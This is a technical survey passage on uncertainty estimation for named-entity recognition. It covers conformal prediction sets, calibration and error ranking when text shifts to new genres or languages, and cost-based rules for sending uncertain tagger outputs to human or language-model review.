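Singer and colleagues define the nonconformity score of an entity of a given type as one minus its probability across the 100 labellings. They calibrate a separate threshold for each type, using real entities of that type. The prediction set for "New York City" might contain only place, both place and organisation, or nothing. An empty set means that the stretch of text is probably not an entity.

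At a 95% target, coverage was about 99% for each of the four entity types, and the sets contained 1.1 to 1.3 types on average. The guarantee applies to all real entities, including those the tagger missed, so the software has to compute a set for every stretch of text that any of the 100 labellings marks. The sets can also help detect stretches wrongly marked as entities. On a corrected version of CoNLL-2003, the sets for stretches that four taggers had wrongly marked averaged only 0.06 to 0.34 types, so most were empty.

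Entity sets do not add up to a guarantee for the sentence. If three entities each have 95% coverage and the misses are independent, all three sets are right only 86% of the time. The combined method therefore raises the target for each entity to 0.95^(1/3) = 98.3%, a step known as the Šidák correction. It then keeps each of the 100 labellings whose entities all belong to their sets. The table gives coverage, with the average number of labellings in brackets:

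| Entities in the sentence | Whole-sentence sets | Combined, no correction | Combined, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% (1.5) | 97.7% (7.6) | 97.7% (7.7) |
| 2 | 94.1% (1.6) | 92.9% (9.3) | 96.2% (16.4) |
| 3 | 91.0% (1.8) | 88.6% (10.2) | 96.4% (24.0) |
| 5 | 90.7% (2.1) | 86.8% (11.8) | 95.7% (28.6) |

The corrected sets meet the target throughout, but they are too long for most reviewers to read. One likely reason is that the rule checks only the entities a labelling contains, so a labelling that leaves out "Sarah", or marks no entities at all, passes automatically. The correction also relies on the number of entities in the tagger's best labelling, which may be wrong.

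### When the right labelling is not among the 100

If the right labelling ranks 101st or lower, no set drawn from the list of 100 can contain it. Singer and colleagues describe returning every possible labelling when a set would need more than the list holds. This preserves the guarantee, but such a set is no use to a reviewer. Their published algorithm instead stops at 100 labellings and gives up the guarantee for that sentence.

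They put the highest achievable coverage at about 99% of sentences and attribute shortfalls at high targets to the list's limit of 100. With a 97.5% target, for example, the corrected combined sets covered 97.0% of sentences with four entities and 96.4% of those with five. A longer list would raise the maximum coverage but require more computation. An operator could also treat any set that reaches the limit as a failure and send the sentence to a person.

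### Limiting wrong entities instead

Earlier work built sets of entities without modelling the rest of the sentence. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) used a span-based tagger, so a set can contain both "New York" and "New York City", even though no single labelling could include both.

On CoNLL-2003, prediction sets meant to contain all of a sentence's entities 90% of the time recovered 75% of the entities on average and included 0.77 wrong stretches of text per sentence. The highest possible average was about 80%, because about 20% of the sentences contain no entities and count as zero.

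Fisch and colleagues mainly propose a different guarantee, a limit k on the average number of wrong entities per sentence. They add stretches in order of probability and stop at a calibrated threshold. With at most 100 candidates per sentence, the threshold has to satisfy

(100 + wrong entities in all n calibration sentences) / (n + 1) ≤ k

The 100 allows for the worst possible new sentence. With 999 calibration sentences and k = 0.5, the prediction sets for those sentences may contain up to 400 wrong entities in total. With only 99 sentences, no threshold qualifies, so every set is empty. This guarantee suits a reviewer with limited time, but it allows any number of missed names, so it is a poor choice for removing personal data.

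*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) sets a limit of 5% for drug labels and 10% for radiology reports on the share of accepted entities that are wrong, and flags all other entities for review. It chooses the lowest threshold at which the error share among accepted calibration entities is within the limit, with no allowance for chance. The error share can go up or down as the threshold rises, so the usual conformal proof does not apply. The paper's claim of a guarantee therefore looks too strong, although the threshold may work well in practice.

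### Set size as an uncertainty score

A larger set suggests more doubt, so its size can serve as an uncertainty score. Rombach and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, test this on a tagger that labels the words on photographed receipts. They propose accepting single-label sets automatically and sending larger ones to a person. With a 98% target, the results were:

| Labels in the set | Share of outputs | Coverage |
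|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 97.3% |
| 4 or more | 1.2% | 97% to 100% |

Under this rule, a person would check 30% of outputs, and 1.7% of the accepted ones would be wrong. But Rombach and Mehdiyev do not report how often the tagger's top label was right in the larger sets, so it is unclear how many errors the review would catch. They also do not compare set size with top probability, a natural baseline.

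Set size is a coarse uncertainty score. An operator with time to check 10% of these outputs could not select them by size alone, because 6.5% have three or more labels and 30% have two or more. When the nonconformity score is one minus the probability, an empty set should be ranked among the most uncertain outputs despite its size of zero, because it means that no candidate was probable enough to include. With the rank score, size is uninformative because every sentence gets a set of about the same size.

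Set size can also fail to reflect differences in coverage between groups. With a single threshold, the average set in the length table above had 1.8 labellings in every group, although coverage fell by five points from the shortest sentences to the longest. On the receipts, the headings of price columns had small sets, averaging 1.3 labels, but only 92.6% coverage.

Coverage here also depends on whether it is counted per word or per receipt. Average coverage per word was about 98%, but 41% of receipts had at least one word whose set missed the right label. With about 40 words per receipt and independent misses, about 55% of receipts would have had at least one miss, so the misses were somewhat clustered.

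### Sets too large to use

Small increases in the coverage target can make sets much larger. On the receipts, raising the target from 98% to 99.5% increased the average set size from 1.4 to 12.1 of the 23 possible labels, and left no single-label sets. For English sentences in WikiNEuRal, with a separate threshold for each language, raising the target from 95% to 97.5% increased the average from 3.3 labellings to 23.9.

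Set size depends on the tagger as much as on the coverage target. On the corrected CoNLL-2003, Singer and colleagues calibrated four taggers to 95% coverage. All came within one percentage point of it, but the taggers' average set sizes ranged from 4.6 to 25.2 labellings. Since coverage was nearly the same for all four, the useful way to compare them is by set size. When all entity types were merged into one, the averages fell to between 1.8 and 4.0, so most of the uncertainty was about entity types rather than where the names were.

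When the exact type is in doubt, a tagger could return a broader one, such as "place" instead of a list of city, country and river. Zhang, Li and Bastani (2024), in *Conformal Structured Prediction*, develop prediction sets in which one coarse label stands for all the finer labels below it.

Another option is to show the alternatives for each name separately. If a set contains nine labellings that combine three types for "Paris" with three for "Ajax", a reviewer needs only two lists of three. Such lists keep every labelling in the original set, so the coverage guarantee still holds, though they may also allow combinations that the set did not contain.

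## Whether scores track accuracy on unseen kinds of input

Most of the results so far come from taggers tested on text like their training data, but the text can change in use. For example, a company may train a tagger on news and then run it on customer emails. A prediction set then loses its coverage guarantee, because the calibration sentences and the new ones are no longer exchangeable. Other uncertainty scores never had a guarantee, so only experiments can show whether they still track accuracy.

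### Kinds of change

| Change | Example for a tagger trained on football reports |
|---|---|
| New sentences of a familiar kind | Next week's reports |
| New names | A player who made his debut yesterday |
| New genre | Fans' tweets about the match |
| New language | A report in Danish |
| Corrupted text | "pairs signd with ajax" |

These changes often occur together. Tweets, for example, also contain new names and misspellings. Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues (2013) say in *Towards Robust Linguistic Analysis Using OntoNotes* that differences in the people, places and events mentioned usually account for much of the accuracy a model loses on text from another source.

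A tagger's measured accuracy can fall on a new dataset because the labelling rules differ, even when the text is similar. *T-NER* (2022), a software library for training taggers, reports an F1 of 91.6, ignoring entity types, for a tagger trained and tested on OntoNotes. The same tagger had an F1 of 65.4 on CoNLL-2003, although both collections contain news. Different annotation guidelines may explain part of the gap. If one set of guidelines marks "the White House" and the other only "White House", the tagger gets the entity wrong with full confidence, because nothing in the text indicates which rule applies.

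Text can be difficult for a tagger even when its genre was in the training data. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam (2022), in *What do we Really Know about State of the Art NER?*, tested three widely used taggers whose training data included all the OntoNotes genres. F1 was above 90 on news but only 71 to 78 on telephone conversations. A tagger trained only on news would probably also do worse on telephone calls, but unfamiliarity would be only part of the reason.

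### New names and typing errors

Confidence scores do not seem to get much worse at ranking errors when names are new. In WNUT-17, the collection of user posts, 98% of the test entities do not appear in the training set, compared with 46% in CoNLL-2003. Yet GLiNER's confidence ranked errors at least as well on WNUT-17 as on CoNLL-2003. Its calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.35 to 0.47 on WNUT-17 and 0.24 to 0.27 on CoNLL-2003.

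Chaganti found that GLiNER's confidence correlated with a document's F1 (0.30 and 0.46 on the two datasets) but not with the share of its entities that were unseen. However, "unseen" here means absent from each dataset's training set, and Chaganti did not train GLiNER on those sets, so the share is only a rough guide to what was new to GLiNER.

Swapping names in otherwise unchanged sentences isolates the effect better. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam did this to test accuracy, replacing "Kostunica" with "Kevin", "Arnav" or "Dodo", and "Beijing" with "Galway". An operator could record the uncertainty score before and after the same swap. If the tagger makes more errors on the new names but the score stays the same, the score does not reflect errors caused by the names alone.

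There is less evidence on typing errors. According to a benchmark site, E-NER, an evidential tagger from Zhang and colleagues, detects misspelt entities with an AUROC of 0.83 and names absent from training with an AUROC of 0.74. These figures measure how well it detects unfamiliar entities, not wrong outputs.

Research on corrupted inputs has mostly used images. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) measures expected calibration error (ECE) on images at increasing levels of corruption and reports that its training method stays better calibrated than most others at every level. It reports a similar advantage for a language model trained on one set of exam questions and tested on three others. Neither test measures whether wrong predictions still get higher uncertainty scores than correct ones.

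### Six genres of English

The most detailed test of calibration across genres is by Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Are Data Augmentation Methods in Named Entity Recognition Applicable for Uncertainty Estimation?*. They fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual pretrained Transformer with 278 million parameters, on one OntoNotes genre at a time and tested each resulting model on all six genres. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. They used the product of an entity's token probabilities as its confidence and calculated the ECE only over entities that the tagger predicted.

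These are the ECEs in percent, without any correction:

| Trained on | Broadcast conversation | Broadcast news | Magazines | Newswire | Telephone | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast conversation | 18.9 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 23.5 | 26.2 | 57.5 |
| Broadcast news | 19.3 | 11.5 | 20.6 | 20.1 | 25.4 | 59.0 |
| Newswire | 20.7 | 15.2 | 22.7 | 11.7 | 27.8 | 60.3 |
| Telephone | 36.7 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 39.1 | 31.2 | 46.4 |

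When a tagger trained on broadcast news was tested on conversation, magazines or newswire, its ECE rose from 11.5% to about 20% and its F1 fell from 90 to about 81. On web text, its ECE was 59.0% and its F1 was 46.9. Web text was difficult even for a tagger trained on it, which had an ECE of 28.9%.

The tagger trained on telephone conversations had a higher ECE on them than any of the other three taggers, so training on a genre did not always give the best calibration on it. Bad training labels may be the reason. In *Annotation Errors and NER*, Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024) found at least four or five sections of the OntoNotes training data in which labels and words were completely misaligned, including one of more than 5,000 lines. The problem mainly affected telephone transcripts.

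None of the standard remedies helped the broadcast news tagger on web text:

| Method | ECE on broadcast news | ECE on web text |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.5% | 59.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 11.3% | 59.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 passes | 11.4% | 59.1% |
| Label smoothing | 11.4% | 59.9% |
| Best data augmentation method for each column | 10.8% | 59.3% |

Label smoothing trains the tagger to give the correct label slightly less than full probability. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training sentences, for example with one person's name replaced by another's. The augmentation methods often improved calibration on familiar genres, but Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the altered sentences stay too close to the originals to help with distant genres. Their 2025 journal version, *Uncertainty Estimation through Data Augmentation in Named Entity Recognition*, also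 finds the benefit mainly on familiar text.

This was not a very fair test of temperature scaling, because the method barely helped on broadcast news either. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the temperature using the loss on held-out text. If that was the usual token-level loss, it mostly reflected tokens labelled O, and a correction fitted on entities might have done better on familiar text. Without web examples, though, that correction still could not have accounted for the much lower accuracy on web text.

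### Did missing labels cause the web result?

An ECE of 59% is high enough to warrant checking the test labels. Suppose a tagger marks 100 names with an average confidence of 0.95, and 90 are right. If annotators never labelled half of the documents, only 45 of those names count as right, and the gap between confidence and accuracy rises from 5 to 50 percentage points even though the tagger hasn't changed.

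Some OntoNotes documents have no name labels. Pradhan and colleagues report that the English part has 2.6 million words with grammatical annotation but only 2.0 million with name annotation. According to AllenNLP's documentation, one common file format puts an asterisk in the entity column on every line of such a document. Software can easily read that as O. A Hugging Face user reported this problem in *named_entity annotations are broken*, after finding a sentence that begins "There was a man named" with every token marked O.

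The web figures also suggest that some entities were left unlabelled. If the broadcast news tagger was overconfident at every level of confidence, an ECE of 59% means that its measured precision on web text was at most 41%. An F1 of 46.9 then requires a recall of at least 55%. Taggers on unfamiliar text more often have lower recall than precision. *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition* (2017) traces low scores on Twitter mostly to missed entities.

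But other evidence suggests otherwise. The Hugging Face user found that the files without name labels were exactly those of the New Testament, which is not one of the six genres. On the standard web test set, an older tagger that Pradhan and colleagues trained on all genres had a precision of 77.7%, and the taggers that Vajjala and Balasubramaniam tested had F1 scores of 80 to 83. The taggers could not have scored this high if half the names had no labels.

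Hashimoto and colleagues also may not have used the standard web test set. Their paper lists 1,366 web test sentences, while Pradhan and colleagues list 1,787. This may be only a copying mistake, since their paper gives the same number for telephone conversations. Ordinary annotation errors are too few to explain the result, since Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala corrected the boundary or type of about 8% of entities across OntoNotes.

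Someone could probably settle the question by rerunning the broadcast news tagger on the standard web test set and reading a sample of its confident errors. Until then, the rise from 11.5% to about 20% on neighbouring genres is the more reliable finding.

### A precision-recall area that hardly moves

Hashimoto and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve. For the broadcast news tagger it was 97.2% on broadcast news and 93.1% on web text. The paper does not state whether right or wrong entities were the positive class, and neither reading is convincing, so it is unclear whether the high figure on web text means the scores still ranked entities well there.

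If wrong entities were the positive class, a random order would have an area of roughly 10% on broadcast news, where about a tenth of the entities were wrong. The 97.2% would then mean almost perfect error detection, far better than any other result for taggers covered here. If right entities were the positive class, a random order would already have an area of about 90% on broadcast news, but at most about 41% on web text. The 93.1% on web text would then mean almost perfect ranking on the text where the tagger did worst.

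One possible explanation is that the calculation left out some predictions, such as entities with no counterpart in the reference labels. The area would then barely reflect the errors a reviewer most needs to catch. The telephone tagger's results are also odd, with a higher area on web text (89.6%) than on newswire (81.3%), although its ECE was worse on web text. These areas are therefore poor evidence that ranking remains reliable when the genre changes.

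### New languages

In a second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues trained mDeBERTa on English sentences from MultiCoNER, a collection of Wikipedia sentences, questions and search queries, and tested it on five languages.

| Test language | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| English | 68.8 | 28.3% |
| German | 64.9 | 31.3% |
| Spanish | 63.5 | 31.2% |
| Hindi | 37.3 | 46.8% |
| Bangla | not reported | 49.6% |

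ECE was already high in English. It rose by only about three points in German and Spanish, but by about 20 in Hindi and Bangla. The increases were roughly smaller for languages with more text in mDeBERTa's pretraining data, so a language missing from the tagger's fine-tuning data can still be well covered in pretraining. Word pieces shared with English may also help in German and Spanish.

Temperature scaling left the Hindi figure unchanged at 46.8%, and dropout gave 47.4%. Replacing words with synonyms in the English training data lowered the Hindi figure to 45.9%, an improvement too small to matter to an operator. The precision-recall area fell from 93.0% in English to 82.0% in Hindi and 79.5% in Bangla, but it is hard to interpret for the same reason as before.

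### Danish tweets and Finnish poetry

Ulmer and colleagues tested ranking more directly. They trained entity taggers on Danish news and tested them on tweets. They also trained part-of-speech taggers on a Finnish collection and tested them on hospital records, online forums, tweets and poetry. Some taggers were LSTMs trained from scratch, and others were fine-tuned BERT models.

Their measure of ranking was Kendall's τ between each token's uncertainty and its loss, which is high when the tagger gave the correct label a low probability. To compute τ, take every pair of tokens and check whether the one with the higher uncertainty also has the higher loss. If there are no ties,

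τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

A τ of 0.5 means 75% of the pairs agree, and 0 means half do. The AUROC columns show how well uncertainty separated the new text from the familiar text. Each figure is an average over five seeds, using the best of several uncertainty scores for that result.

| Tagger | Danish τ: news | Danish τ: tweets | Danish AUROC | Finnish τ: familiar | Finnish τ: new | Finnish AUROC |
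|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single LSTM | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| BERT with dropout | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| BERT with a density model | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

In Danish, the BERT taggers' uncertainty was clearly higher on tweets than on news, but it ranked tokens much less well within the tweets. The LSTMs' uncertainty hardly differed between tweets and news, and it ranked tokens about as well on both.

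Ulmer and colleagues conclude that LSTMs give more reliable uncertainty on unfamiliar text. The Danish results support this, but they come from only 109 tweets, and retraining with five seeds does not show how much the result would change with a different 109 tweets. In Finnish, with 2,122 test sentences, τ fell by about a third for both the LSTMs and the BERT tagger with a density model. That BERT tagger still had the highest τ on the new text.

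The Danish taggers were also weak. The ensemble had the best macro F1 (F1 averaged over labels, with rare ones given equal weight), at only 0.33 on news and 0.25 on tweets, although accuracy was about 95%. Most tokens were easy O's, so τ mainly compares those with one another. One Danish LSTM had a τ of 0.55 on tweets but a macro F1 of 0.07, so a nearly useless tagger can still rank tokens well.

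At sentence level, most correlations were negative, which by the paper's definition means that sentences with higher uncertainty had lower loss. The paper's text describes negative values as meaning the opposite, so the sentence-level results are hard to interpret.

More training data sometimes made the scores worse. On Danish tweets, the correlation was higher for BERT taggers trained on 1,000 sentences than for those trained on 2,000 or 4,000. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that longer fine-tuning makes a model lose features that would have raised its uncertainty, but they did not test this. Mutual information should in theory be especially high on unfamiliar text, but it stayed low in the sentences they inspected.

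This study and the one by Hashimoto and colleagues are dated. They used LSTMs, BERT and mDeBERTa, and neither tested span-based taggers or language models that generate entities as text.

### From company filings to tweets in 2026

In the newest test of taggers under shift, Zheng and colleagues trained a BERT tagger and a small language model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) on company filings, then tested both on filings, financial news and general tweets. They set every temperature and threshold on filings before looking at the other texts, as an operator would have to.

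| Score | AUROC: filings | News | Tweets | ECE: filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, top probability | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, entity text | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Qwen, share of five samples | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The score that worked best on filings was the worst or nearly the worst on the other texts, so an operator who chose a score by its results on filings would have chosen badly for tweets. BERT's top probability lost most of its ranking ability on the other texts, while the probability of the entity's own text lost much less. The share of sampled lists containing an entity gave mediocre results on every kind of text, but those results hardly changed from one kind to another.

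BERT's calibration, by contrast, stayed good. On news, 39% of its entities were right and the ECE was 0.07, so its average confidence must have been between 32% and 46%. On filings, 67% were right and the ECE was 0.10, so its average confidence must have been at least 56%. Confidence fell along with accuracy, but it fell for right and wrong entities alike, so good calibration on new text is no evidence that a model's scores rank right entities above wrong ones. Hashimoto and colleagues found the reverse problem, confidence that stayed far too high.

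Scores with a low ECE can also be unreliable at the highest confidence levels, where errors matter most. For the sampled lists, accuracy rose with confidence at low and middle levels on all three texts, but on news and tweets it fell in the group with the highest confidence. A rule that accepted only entities found in all five lists would have relied on exactly that group.

None of these figures covers missed entities. BERT found 74% of the entities in filings, 38% in news and 18% in tweets, so the list ranked by score was missing more than four in five of the entities in tweets.

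The tweets are an extreme case, because they are not about finance and were annotated under different rules. Zheng and colleagues also kept only tweets whose entities all fitted the study's three types, which removed 2,179 of 2,807. The models were small and had little training data. A Qwen model three times larger, trained once, had an F1 of 46 on filings and 48 on tweets, so its accuracy did not fall. Its uncertainty scores still had AUROCs of only 0.64 to 0.66 on tweets.

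### Why scores fail on unfamiliar text

One cause is confident extrapolation. Many networks consist of units that output either zero or their input. Far from the training data, the logits of such a network grow roughly in a straight line, so doubling the distance roughly doubles the gap between the top two labels. With two labels, the top probability then changes as follows:

| Distance | Gap between logits | Top probability |
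|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.9997 |

As a token's vector moves farther out, the tagger's probability approaches 1, even though the tagger has learned nothing new. Ulmer and colleagues cite proofs that this happens in the limit. Transformers rescale their vectors inside the network, so a token cannot move arbitrarily far out, and the effect is weaker than in the table. Confidence can also fall on new text, as it did for Zheng and colleagues' BERT tagger.

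Temperature scaling cannot correct this, because it learns one number from familiar text. Suppose it lowers a tagger's confidence from 0.95 to 0.90 because 90% of those labels are right on news. On tweets, the tagger produces the same logits, but only 60% of the labels are right. The corrected confidence is still 0.90, which is 30 points too high.

Dropout has a different weakness, because all its passes share one set of learned features. Suppose a tagger trained on edited news relies on capital letters to find names. On "ajax won", each pass drops some units, but the remaining ones still mostly encode capitalisation. All 20 passes may agree on O, so mutual information is close to zero and the missed name looks reliably tagged. In Hashimoto and colleagues' tests, dropout took 18 times as long as a single pass and left the ECE on web text unchanged.

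Ensembles have a better chance of tracking accuracy on unseen kinds of input because separately trained copies can learn different features, though copies trained on the same edited news may all rely on capital letters. Hashimoto and colleagues cite Ovadia and colleagues' 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods under dataset shift as evidence that ensembles and dropout are often well calibrated.

*Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests models that estimate blood pressure from a light sensor on the skin. Models trained to output their own uncertainty did better than the others, but their uncertainty still needed checking on data from other sources. Recalibration helped the dropout models considerably, and it tended to help more the further the new data were from the training data.

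### How much ranking ability remains

On new kinds of text, scores usually rank outputs less well, but still better than chance. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, every score except the probability of the type label had an AUROC above 0.6 on news and tweets. GLiNER's AUROC stayed above 0.75 on news, user posts and long articles. Even the BERT taggers that degraded most on Danish tweets still had a positive τ.

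GLiNER's results are encouraging, but they are not a strict test on unfamiliar text. It was trained on a very broad range of entities labelled by a language model, so user posts may have been less new to it than tweets were to a tagger trained on 1,000 sentences from filings. Starting from a broadly trained tagger may make the scores more reliable than changing the scoring formula would.

An AUROC of 0.62 is much less useful than one of 0.92. If the scores of right and wrong entities follow normal curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 20% of the right entities catches 87% of the errors at an AUROC of 0.92 but only 34% at 0.62, compared with 20% for random flagging.

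The tagger's accuracy limits how much ranking its outputs by confidence can help. On financial news, 59% of the language model's whole-sentence outputs contained an error, and keeping only the few with the highest confidence lowered this to between 15% and 25%. On tweets, about 95% contained an error, and no score could separate out a usefully large group of correct outputs.

### Checking a score on new text

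An operator can find out how a score behaves on a new source by labelling a small sample:

1. Draw at least 50 documents at random from the new source. Choosing only doubtful ones would distort the results.
2. Ask someone to label them without seeing the tagger's output, following the same guidelines as the training data.
3. Run the tagger and record each predicted entity's confidence and whether it was right. List the missed entities separately.
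4. Compute precision, recall, average confidence and AUROC, and compare them with the same figures for familiar text.
5. Count the errors among the entities above the cut-off already in use.
6. Read the 20 most confident errors, looking for annotation mistakes and differences in guidelines.

Step 5 matters because overall calibration can look good even when the entities with the highest confidence scores are often wrong. For the same reason, Zheng and colleagues advise checking precision at the chosen threshold on text from the new domain.

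A sample of this size can reveal only large changes. With 200 predicted entities, 60 of them wrong, an observed AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.83. This is precise enough to distinguish 0.92 from 0.62, but not 0.75 from 0.70. If 5 of 100 entities above the cut-off are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. If none are wrong, it is probably below 3%. These ranges widen if errors cluster within documents.

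If the AUROC is still high but average confidence is well above precision, the operator can refit the calibration on the sample. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, recalibration will not help, and the labelled documents are more useful as training data. If recall has fallen sharply, the operator needs a tagger better suited to the new text.

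## Using scores to decide what to escalate

Escalation means sending an uncertain output to a stronger model or a person, and abstention means withholding it. Both need a cut-off score, and the best one depends on how much harm an error does, how much work a review takes and how often the reviewer is wrong.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong output, c the cost of a review, and r the chance that the output is still wrong after the review. Accepting the output has an expected loss of pL, while reviewing it has an expected loss of c + rL. Review is the cheaper choice when

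p > c/L + r

Suppose an error carries a loss of 20, a review carries a loss of 1, and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time. The cut-off for review is then a 1/20 + 0.02 = 7% chance of error. At a 10% chance of error, accepting the output has an expected loss of 2.0 and reviewing it has an expected loss of 1.4. At a 3% chance, the expected loss from accepting falls to 0.6, while the expected loss from reviewing is still 1.4.

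Chow's rule, in the general form given by Estienne and colleagues, is to reject an output when its expected loss exceeds the expected loss from rejecting it. When rejected outputs go to a reviewer, the loss from rejection includes the reviewer's own errors, which can matter even when they are rare. In the hospital notes tested in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), two human annotators found 99.3% and 98.8% of the dates, while one of the taggers found 99.9%. A person redoing all of that tagger's work on dates would probably have missed more of them than the tagger did.

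When the reviewer is a language model, c is often tiny and r largely determines the cut-off. If a call costs 0.02 and the model is wrong on 15% of the outputs it receives, the cut-off is 15.1%. The wording of the request can also change r. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports that a language model found personal identifiers in clinical text when asked to list them, but rejected a quarter of the true identifiers when asked to verify the same passages as candidates.

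A reviewer who sees the tagger's label may simply approve it, which makes r highest where the tagger is wrong. If the reviewer misses half of the tagger's errors and never changes a correct output to a wrong one, a review prevents only half of the expected loss, so the cut-off becomes 1/(0.5 × 20) = 10%.

Some errors can also be worse than others. In redaction, suppose that leaving a real name visible counts as a loss of 20 and deleting an ordinary word counts as a loss of 2. For a word with probability q of being a name, the average loss is 20q for leaving it in and 2(1 − q) for deleting it. A review again counts as a loss of 1 and goes wrong 2% of the time. The policy with the lowest average loss is to leave the word in if q is below about 5%, delete it if q is above about 41%, and ask a person in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*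 (2026) uses two thresholds in this way to match database records, with human review between them and automatic decisions on either side.

### When the stated probabilities are wrong

Suppose a tagger assigns each of 1,000 outputs a 5% chance of error, but 15% of them are wrong. The operator accepts them all because 5% is below the 7% cut-off.

| | If 5% are wrong | If 15% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
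| Accept all 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Review all 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

The operator expected to lose 1,000 and loses 3,000, which is 1,600 more than reviewing everything would have cost. In the opposite case, where the stated chance of error is 15% but the true chance is 5%, the operator wastes 400 by reviewing outputs unnecessarily. Miscalibration does no harm when the stated and true chances fall on the same side of the cut-off. For example, an output with a stated 20% chance of error and a true chance of 50% goes to a reviewer either way.

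Some tools produce scores that should not be used in the formula. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction software, combines pattern matching with a tagger. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), its pattern matchers return a fixed score of 0.85 or 1.0, depending on whether a checksum validates the match. A score of 0.85 from a pattern matcher does not mean a 15% chance of error.

An operator with labelled text can avoid probabilities altogether by trying each possible cut-off on the raw score and adding up the costs. In the earlier example of 1,000 entities with 100 errors, flagging the 200 most uncertain entities caught 60 of the errors. With the same costs as before:

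| Policy | Accepted errors | Reviews | Reviewer's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Review the 200 most uncertain | 800 | 200 | 80 | 1,080 |
| Review everything | 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |

A cut-off chosen for its results on one set of documents will look slightly too good on that set, so it needs to be tested on other documents. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) does this for a small language model that scores educational assessments and passes doubtful decisions to a larger one. It selects the cheapest cut-off that keeps agreement with the reference scores, measured by Cohen's kappa, within 0.02 of the larger model's, and uses cross-validation to check that choosing the cut-off this way inflates the results only slightly. With Claude models, the cascade cut costs by 76%. Kappa was 0.017 lower than with the large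 model alone, but the 95% interval included losses of up to 0.039, almost twice the tolerance.

Another approach is to set a precision target for the accepted outputs. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study that extracts facts from police crash reports, defines the review budget as the share of flagged items that a person must check to reach a given precision. On held-out data, it reports a precision of 0.906 for its pooled budget, with a lower confidence bound of 0.844. The study uses precision rather than accuracy because positive cases are rare, so a system could meet an accuracy target with hardly any review. A tagger would have the same problem when most tokens are marked O.

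### A fixed amount of review time

Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers and must choose which outputs to show them. If all errors are equally serious and all reviews take equally long, the best policy is to start with the output most likely to be wrong and work down the list until time runs out. This requires only a good ranking, so GLiNER's confidence would be usable even though it is far too high to be read as a probability.

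Calibration matters again when some errors are more harmful than others, because the benefit of a review is then (p − r)L. With r at 2%, reviewing an output with a 12% chance of an error and a loss of 100 has a benefit of 10, while reviewing one with a 42% chance of an error and a loss of 20 has a benefit of 8. The operator should therefore review the first output before the second, even though it is less likely to contain an error. If review times differ, the operator can divide each benefit by the minutes the review takes.

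*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applies similar reasoning to dollar totals estimated from AI-labelled administrative text. It makes a text's chance of human review proportional to the money the text represents times √(f(1 − f)), where f is the calibrated probability of the label. A text that covers thousands of records can therefore be worth reading even if its label is only mildly uncertain.

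A better ranking can greatly reduce how many cases people need to review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tests this on 136 patients whose courses of treatment a language model had worked out from their records. To bring the remaining error rate down to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of patients when the order was random, 62% when patients were ranked by the model's stated confidence, and still 45% when they were ranked by the study's own score. The clinicians were reviewing whole patients rather than individual tags.

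### LinkNER and GPT-3.5

LinkNER, which Zhang, Gao and two co-authors published in 2024, was an early test of escalation from a tagger to a large language model. Its models are now old, so its results are mainly of historical interest. The tagger scores every stretch of up to four words and sends each uncertain one to GPT-3.5 as a multiple-choice question, with the entity types and "Non-entity" as the options. The prompt also includes a description and one example of each type.

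GPT-3.5 was poor at finding entities unaided, with an F1 of 42.5 on the user posts of WNUT-17. Combining it with the tagger worked much better than using either alone:

| Uncertainty score | Tagger's F1 | F1 with GPT-3.5 | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 51.8 | 65.1 | 59.7% |
| Entropy | 51.8 | 65.5 | 60.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 49.1 | 66.7 | 13.8% |
| Evidential, BERT-base | 51.7 | 73.0 | 85.1% |
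| Evidential, BERT-large | 51.3 | 72.1 | 55.7% |

The dropout version gained 17.6 points while sending far less text to GPT-3.5 than the others. The evidential version with BERT-base gained 21.3 points, but GPT-3.5 made most of its decisions. The comparison doesn't show which score ranks errors best, because each version sent a different share of the text. The "dropout" score is the mean of the entropies from each pass, so it ignores disagreement between passes.

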